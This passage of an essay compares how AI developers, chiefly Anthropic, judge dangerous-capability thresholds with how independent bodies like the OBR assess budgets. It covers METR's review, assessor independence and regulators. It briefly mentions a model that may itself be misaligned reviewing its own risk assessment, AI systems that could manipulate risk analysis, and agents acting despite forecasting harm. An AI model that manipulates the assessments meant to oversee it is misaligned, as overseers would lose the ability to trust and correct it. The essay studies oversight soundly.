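He had doubts about Anthropic's method of gathering a lot of data and then making an overall judgment, and he wanted to know what score would have led to the opposite verdict. He expects somebody to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he expects the models' abilities to jump when that happens. He is not convinced that these tests would detect the jump in advance.

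Anthropic could easily address the first doubt by announcing before testing that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 from any team would count as crossing the threshold. It might pick the wrong number, and staff might be tempted to design tests that keep scores below it, but outsiders could check the verdict against the rule. The second doubt is harder to address because the tests measure what people can do with a model in a day or two, while the worry is about what someone will work out later.

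The tests are also slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence for the September verdict, found that Anthropic relied mainly on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. A company can repeat an automated test every few days during training, but not one that requires recruiting dozens of scientists.

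### What a yes-or-no verdict hides

A verdict that a model "does not cross" a threshold combines a forecast with a decision about how sure the assessors need to be, as Rudner argued of scientists who accept a hypothesis. Suppose the assessors estimate a 10 per cent chance that a model crosses the threshold. Unnecessary safeguards would do 1 unit of harm through lost sales and frustrated users, while leaving out necessary ones would do 20.

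| | Cost if the model crosses (10%) | Cost if it doesn't (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguards | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Leave them out | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |

The assessors' best guess is that the model does not cross the threshold, but the company should still add the safeguards, because the 10 per cent chance that it does is above the level of about 5 per cent at which they become worthwhile. But suppose that only 5 of the 20 units of harm would fall on the company, and its executives consider only their own losses. Leaving the safeguards out then has an expected loss of 0.5 units and looks like the better choice. Jeffrey's remedy would be to publish the 10 per cent estimate so that others could see which losses the executives had considered. Anthropic described its uncertainty about the earlier models in words, which readers can't use in a calculation like this one.

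Anthropic has acted more cautiously than its verdicts alone would suggest, giving Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as the two previous Fable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and hacking, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. The policy's main planned protection for a model over CB-2 is safeguards covering a wider range of uses, so the verdict probably made less difference to Fable's users than to Mythos's.

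The company also controls the definition of the threshold. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern", about two weeks before it released Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording may well be better, and the timing doesn't prove a motive. But a chancellor who rewrote a fiscal rule two weeks before a Budget would face the same question about motive, and an independent forecaster could say whether the government would have met the old rule.

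### The second threshold that week

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

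In its system card of 9 November, Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's rate of progress.

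The difference between the filing and the system card still matters to anyone deciding which to rely on. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers have a reason to include every warning, whereas a system card accompanies a product launch. The filing gives some support to Mowshowitz's objection to the card's conclusion.

### Public bodies that test, warn and report

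Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and publishes research, including the study of agents that acted despite their own forecasts of harm. It is part of the science ministry, which funds it, and began in 2023 with £100 million. It has no statutory right to examine models, so it depends on agreements with companies for access, and it cannot stop a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also tests models by agreement with companies.

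The American government can use trade law to stop a model, without relying on the testing centre. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Fable 5 returned in July, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026).

The European Union goes furthest in law. Its AI Act sets rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, and can ask the office to demand information from a company.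 This clearly separates the panel, which warns, from the office, which decides. But a company can release a model without the office's approval.

Two other bodies report on AI in general. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts summarise the evidence with support from the British government. Like the OBR and the CBO, it makes no policy recommendations. The UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members are appointed by the General Assembly for three years, also reports on evidence without prescribing policy. Neither body assesses particular models before their release.

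| Who assesses the harm | Who decides | Who appoints and pays the assessor | Can the public read it before the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | No, the system card comes out with the model |
| OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | No, reports come out at launch |
| Google DeepMind's staff | Governance bodies inside the company | Google | No |
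| British and American testing bodies | The company | Their governments | Usually not |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office | European Commission | An alert can come before or after release |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | Britain, with other countries nominating advisers | Yes, but it does not assess individual releases |
| UN scientific panel | Governments | The General Assembly appoints | Yes, but it does not assess individual releases |

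The assessors with the most protection from the developers are thus the furthest from any particular release.

### Which protections the AI bodies have

No assessor inside an AI company is protected from dismissal as the heads of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) are. Anthropic gives its outside reviewers some protection. They can't have a financial interest in the company, their income should not depend entirely on AI developers, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review. The UK's AI Security Institute has less protection than the OBR because it is part of a ministry.

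The best evidence that appointment and pay affect auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the pay mattered by itself. It also relied on rechecking, which is easy for chimney emissions but much harder for an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

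Only some assessors, such as the AI Office, have a right to information. METR depended on Anthropic's consent. The company gave it an unusual amount of access, including a private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on that material. These are good terms for a voluntary arrangement, but a company can still refuse the next request, whereas the British government could not lawfully refuse one from the OBR.

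AI developers have adopted publication of their risk assessments more readily than any other protection. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind after the company disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. But outsiders nearly always read an assessment after the decision has been made. Publishing earlier could delay releases considerably at the present pace. Anthropic gives outside reviewers of a Risk Report 30 days, and Mythos 5.2 was released 69 days after Mythos 5.1. A 30-day wait before each release would have taken up almost half of that time.

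A comply-or-explain duty would require executives who reject an assessment to give their reasons in public. OpenAI's frameworks don't commit it to publishing any disagreement between its leadership and the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It lets outside reviewers publish their objections, but its policy doesn't require it to answer them. The AI Office may act on an alert from the scientific panel but does not have to.

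Nobody yet scores past AI risk forecasts the way the OBR and the Bank of England score their own forecasts. Anthropic comes closest, because each Risk Report must review what has changed since the last one. In August 2026 it disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier risk ratings accordingly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page report, calls the revision quiet. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting its own record, but nobody can measure how wrong a rating of "low" was unless the rating has a number attached.

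The last protection, a separate judge of compliance like the Dutch Council of State, exists in Europe, where the AI Office can decide whether a company has broken the law. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. Its policy requires outside review only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information. Unless the Trust steps in, Anthropic can therefore avoid a review that might have overturned its conclusion.

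### How far the comparison with budgets holds

Budget forecasters can check their forecasts against results every year. If a forecaster's growth errors typically vary by 1.3 percentage points, a steady bias of one point becomes clear in about seven years. Catastrophes are too rare for a similar check to show whether an assessor who puts the risk at 1 per cent a year is more accurate than one who puts it at 0.1 per cent.

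| Years without a catastrophe | Probability if the risk is 1% a year | Probability if the risk is 0.1% a year | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 2.5 |

If the yearly risk of a serious incident is either 1% or 0.1%, ten years without one are hardly any evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 330 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. An assessor who understates the risk tenfold to please her employer could therefore finish her career without any incident casting doubt on her estimate.

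Smaller predictions can stand in for the large one. A company could publish the probability that someone will get around a safeguard within three months, or the score it expects its next model to get on a biology test, and an outsider could grade these forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a similar forecast. In February 2026 the company set a goal of having, by January 2027, a method of its own that matched all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding ways around its safeguards. It expressed "moderate confidence" and reported success in October, although it had chosen the goal and judged the result itself. Good scores on such predictions would show that an assessor is careful and honest about ordinary matters, but they would be weaker evidence of her judgment about events that have never happened.

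Models also change faster than assessors can study them. METR's review covered the models that existed on 15 July and came out 113 days later, by which time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The OBR's forecasts go out of date too, but the tax system it studies changes little from year to year. A track record is less useful when the thing being forecast keeps changing, because an assessor who was right about last year's models may have relied on weaknesses that the new ones don't have.

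Growth forecasters work mostly from public data, but only an AI developer can see how its models behave during training and what its staff have noticed. A legal right to that information, like the OBR's, would help an outside assessor, but the assessor would also need to know what to ask for.

Some of the evidence about models' risks comes from the models themselves. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misalignment in models such as itself. That review may catch mistakes, but it is a poor check on misalignment because Claude might itself be misaligned. The company's policy warns that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate it.

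The rules are even less stable than Britain's fiscal rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as the Trust's new powers, but the largest weakened a commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version bound the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped by itself, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument about the decision to pause, not the forecast of risk, so an independent assessor would not resolve it.

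The comparison is strongest on motive. A finance minister wants a forecast that permits spending, and an AI executive wants one that permits a release. In both cases, a small change in the forecast can matter if it crosses a threshold, and whoever sets the threshold can change the result without changing the forecast. But executives do not always act on this motive. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

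### Assessors inside the company or outside it

People who work on a model every day see failures that never appear in a test report. They can also act during training, while an outsider who waits for the finished model would be too late. OpenAI's pause in August followed its own internal tests. Assessors also have to know which options are being considered, as the American committee on chemical risks argued in 1983. An AI assessor who knows which safeguards the engineers could build can estimate the risk under each.

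In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for a stronger kind of insider, an internal auditor who works for the company but reports to the board instead of the executives. Internal auditors would check whether the company's risk management works, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and give staff somewhere to report concerns. Banks and other large firms already have them. The idea is cheap and quick to adopt, and the same executives would no longer both approve a forecast and act on it. Its weakness is that directors also answer to shareholders, who may have paid a high price for their shares.

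Much of the case for outside bodies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and to support independent assessments. The argument can be right even though companies have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors.

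METR's review is better evidence than either statement, because outsiders saw the company's private data and reached a less reassuring conclusion about the early-warning threshold. They did not find that Anthropic had misjudged the overall risk. The review shows that the same evidence supported a different reading, which the public would not otherwise have heard from anyone with access to the data. One review can't show that outsiders are more accurate, since nobody knows yet who was right.

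Outside assessors also have biases. A testing group that wants access to a developer's models next year may soften its criticism, and one that raises money by warning about AI may exaggerate the risks. A government institute may be lenient toward a company its government favors. Using several reviewers with different sources of income would make it less likely that they all share the same bias, but it would take more of the developer's time.

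The two cases are mostly compatible. Insiders can make the first assessment and stop a dangerous training run, and an outside body with a legal right to the same data can publish its own estimate before a major release. The CBO and the White House's forecasters work in roughly this way, though the CBO doesn't need the White House's permission to see data. For AI, the outside body would also need funding that neither the developer nor a single minister could withdraw, and enough skilled staff to finish its assessment in weeks. The developer's executives could still release the model over the body's objections, but they would have to explain why before anyone used it.
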